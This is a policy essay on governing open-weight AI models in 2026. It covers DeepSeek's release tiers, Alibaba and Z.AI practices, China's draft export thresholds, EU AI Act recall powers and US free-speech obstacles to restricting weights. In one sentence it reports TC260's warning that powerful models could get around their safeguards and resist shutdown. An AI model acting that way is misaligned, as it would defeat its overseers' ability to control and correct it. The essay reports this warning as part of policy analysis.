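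Evaluators with only API access can check how the hosted service behaves, but they need the weights to learn what a determined user could do with them. Fangcun's chief executive, Li Xiaojian, has said that open models give outsiders more room for scrutiny (Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*). Most outsiders get the weights only after publication, when DeepSeek can no longer correct a mistake. If DeepSeek withholds a model, outsiders can't easily tell whether it was too dangerous or just more profitable as a paid service. Giving a few independent evaluators the weights before each L2 or L3 decision would help with both problems. DeepSeek would have to trust them not to leak the files, which is easier with three laboratories than with the thousands of researchers who applied for LLaMA.

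### Other Chinese developers in the autumn of 2026

DeepSeek was unusual in publishing a rule, but other Chinese companies were also becoming more careful. Alibaba kept the weights of its flagship Qwen model private but continued to publish smaller models, including Qwen4-35B-A3B, which appeared in the same week as DeepSeek's policy.

Safety may have had little to do with Alibaba's choice. The company had also kept Qwen3-Max private in 2025, and a company that sells computing services earns more from its best model if customers must use it on the company's servers. The motive doesn't change the immediate effect on misuse, but a commercial motive gives less assurance about the next model, because Alibaba could publish a dangerous one if that became good for business.

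Alibaba and Tencent also released advanced models with reduced ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to Actualno, and Moonshot reduced its models' cyber abilities too. This lets a developer publish the weights while holding back one dangerous skill. Leaving material that teaches the skill out of the training data should work better than training the model to refuse, because a user who wants the skill back has to find that material and pay for more training.

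Reducing a model's offensive skills also makes it less useful to defenders. After the July break-in, an open model that knew little about attacks would have helped Hugging Face less than GLM-5.2 did.

Z.AI carried out a security review before it published GLM-5.3. That was the right time for one, because the model was much better than GLM-5.2 at exploiting a flaw. But a review matters most if it can lead to a decision not to publish, and Z.AI published the weights after this one.

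American developers were slowing down at an earlier stage of development. On 18 November OpenAI described pausing the internal training of models to meet its safety standards. Anthropic moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, and on 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested a speed limit on AI systems that help develop their successors. DeepSeek's tiers apply when a model is nearly ready to release, so they would not prevent the company from training a very dangerous model and keeping it on its own servers, where somebody might steal it.

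### China's draft export controls

The Chinese government had given developers little reason to expect a ban on open weights. Its rules mostly covered public online services inside the country, so companies could upload weights to international hubs with little interference. On 16 July Moonshot released Kimi K3, and a day later President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source" (The Wire China, *Can China Keep Its AI Open*, 2026). Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, was surprised that Beijing still allowed the release of such a capable model. Webster (2026) observed in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that people had been predicting a crackdown since January 2025, but releases had continued.

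Beijing has security reasons to want open weights. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* explained that banks, government departments and the military can run them offline on secret data, without depending on a foreign provider that might cut them off. But officials were starting to worry about the risks. In September the national standards committee TC260 published a new version of its AI safety framework and warned for the first time that the most powerful models could get around their safeguards and resist shutdown.

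Under China's draft export controls, a developer that needs an export license would have to get it before uploading weights to a public hub, because uploading makes them available in every country at once. The draft identifies advanced models by three measures: 10^26 operations of training compute, two trillion parameters, and a place among the ten highest-ranked models.

These measures would select quite different models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and is therefore well over the mark for size. But a large model does not necessarily take much computing to train, because many of today's models use only a small part of their weights for each word. A common estimate of training operations is six times the number of active parameters times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. An imaginary model with three trillion parameters, of which 100 billion are active at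 a time, trained on 30 trillion tokens, would take

6 × 10^11 × (3 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 operations,

less than a fifth of the draft's mark for computing.

Size is easy to check, since anyone with the file can count the model's parameters, but a developer can stay under a size limit by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters. The amount of computing used is harder to verify from outside. It is also a poor measure of a model that learned most of its skills by imitating another one, because distillation takes little computing. A ranking comes closest to measuring ability, but a developer can't know in advance where its model will rank, and the rank depends on which list officials use.

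A restriction based on ranking would also be temporary. A developer whose model ranked ninth in July and fourteenth in November could presumably publish it in November without meeting that condition. As with Mythos Preview, such a delay gives people time to repair software, but it does much less against a danger that nobody can repair in a few months, such as help with making a biological weapon.

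None of this would affect copies of models that are already public, and a Chinese license can't stop a developer in another country from publishing an equivalent model. Sharing weights freely inside China while keeping them from foreigners would also be difficult, since anyone with an account on a Chinese hub could upload them elsewhere. LLaMA's weights leaked even though Meta had far fewer users to control. If China adopts the draft in this form, developers of the largest models may therefore have to choose between offering a hosted service and delivering the files privately to approved customers.

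### What the European Union could recall

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. This power sounds much more suitable for models already in circulation. A provider that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models took effect on 2 August 2026.

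The EU AI Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from some documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. It presumes such a risk when training took more than 10^25 operations, one tenth of the amount in China's draft. The imaginary model above would therefore be presumed to pose systemic risk in the EU, although it would be far below the draft's computing threshold. If its provider offered it in the EU, the provider would have to assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents, wherever it has its headquarters.

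A provider can recall a hosted model simply by switching off the service for European customers, but it's hard to say what recalling downloaded weights would mean. The Act defines recall of an AI system as "any measure aiming to achieve" the system's return to the provider or an end to its use by the organizations that have it, and it has no separate definition for models.

Returning a file accomplishes nothing if the sender keeps a copy. But the definition covers measures that aim at a result, so a provider could probably comply by seriously trying. It could delete its own page, ask hubs to remove mirrors, write to every company it knows is using the model, and publish the files' hashes with a list of affected derivatives. This would be roughly the procedure Luccioni and colleagues proposed for datasets, plus a fine for a provider that refused.

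A recall under the EU AI Act could substantially reduce businesses' use of a model. A European bank or hospital would have strong reasons to stop using a recalled model even if it had downloaded the files lawfully under the MIT License, because that license gives permission only under copyright law and doesn't limit what a safety regulator can prohibit. Companies that build the model into products are separately responsible for those products under the Act, so national authorities could also act against them directly. But the authorities would probably never contact a person who has the weights on a laptop. The recall would therefore remove the model mainly from businesses, where it was least likely to cause deliberate harm.

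The Commission would also have to collect the fine. A large company with European customers has assets and sales to lose. A laboratory in Hangzhou or Beijing that only uploads files may have neither, though it would still want European businesses to trust its next model. There appears to be no public case yet of the Commission requiring anyone to recall open weights, so it is uncertain how it would interpret "recall".

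The power may have most of its effect as a threat. A provider that knows it might have to contact every user has a reason to keep records of who they are, or to test more thoroughly before it publishes. The Commission can also ask for restrictions earlier, when a provider has put a model on its own servers but not yet released the weights. DeepSeek's separate approval for each channel would be most useful to a regulator at that stage.

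### The dispute in the United States

In the United States, much of the argument concerns Chinese models that American companies already use. In KrASIA's *Why open-weight AI is the new frontier in the US-China tech race*, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies called open models "probably one of the trickiest" issues in AI policy. A company can run the Chinese models without sending its data to China, but their developers don't publish the training data, so hidden flaws are harder to rule out.

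OpenAI and Anthropic compete with open models that customers can run themselves for less, so restrictions on open weights would help the two companies' sales. Their safety arguments may still be right, but this commercial interest is a good reason to ask for evidence that others can check. During the suspension of Fable 5, Anthropic asked for a clear legal process. For an open-weight model, that process would have to finish before publication.

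American export law generally doesn't control technology that someone has already published for anyone to obtain without restriction. This exception is reasonable as far as it goes, because requiring a license to send a file to France serves no purpose if people there can already download it. Oddly, it also means a developer might need a license to email its weights to one foreign customer but not to publish them for everyone.

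The Commerce Department last tried to control weights in January 2025, when it announced license requirements for closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as in the Chinese draft, but exempted published weights. That May, it announced that it would drop the rule. To cover open weights, the government would have to require permission before anyone published them, and the constitutional protection of free speech would be an obstacle.

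American courts are especially suspicious of rules that make people ask permission before they publish. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the Constitution protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A developer could argue that weights deserve the same protection, since researchers publish, study and build on them.

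The government could reply that nobody reads a model's billions of weights to learn what their author thinks. It could also rely on *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), in which another appeals court agreed that code was speech but still upheld a ban on posting a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs. The court allowed the ban because it targeted what the program did, not what it expressed. A narrow rule for models that can plan attacks on power grids would fit that reasoning fairly well. A rule for every model above a certain size would be harder to defend, because it would also stop many models from being published that nobody had shown to be dangerous.

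Most American law does not reach DeepSeek's developers in Hangzhou, but Congress or the administration could forbid government agencies and their contractors to use Chinese models. That would be the easiest rule to justify and enforce. They could also try to make American hubs and cloud companies remove the weights. Americans who wanted to read or study the weights could then claim a right to receive information from abroad, which the Supreme Court recognized in 1965 when it struck down a law on foreign political mail.

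Even if a ban on hosting survived in court, the models would remain on Chinese hubs such as Alibaba's ModelScope, and Americans who already had the files could keep running them. Large companies would probably comply, since they have contracts and reputations to protect. Hobbyists and small firms might turn to unofficial copies, which would be riskier if they couldn't check the hashes against DeepSeek's originals. An American ban should therefore at least allow the official hashes and documentation to stay online.
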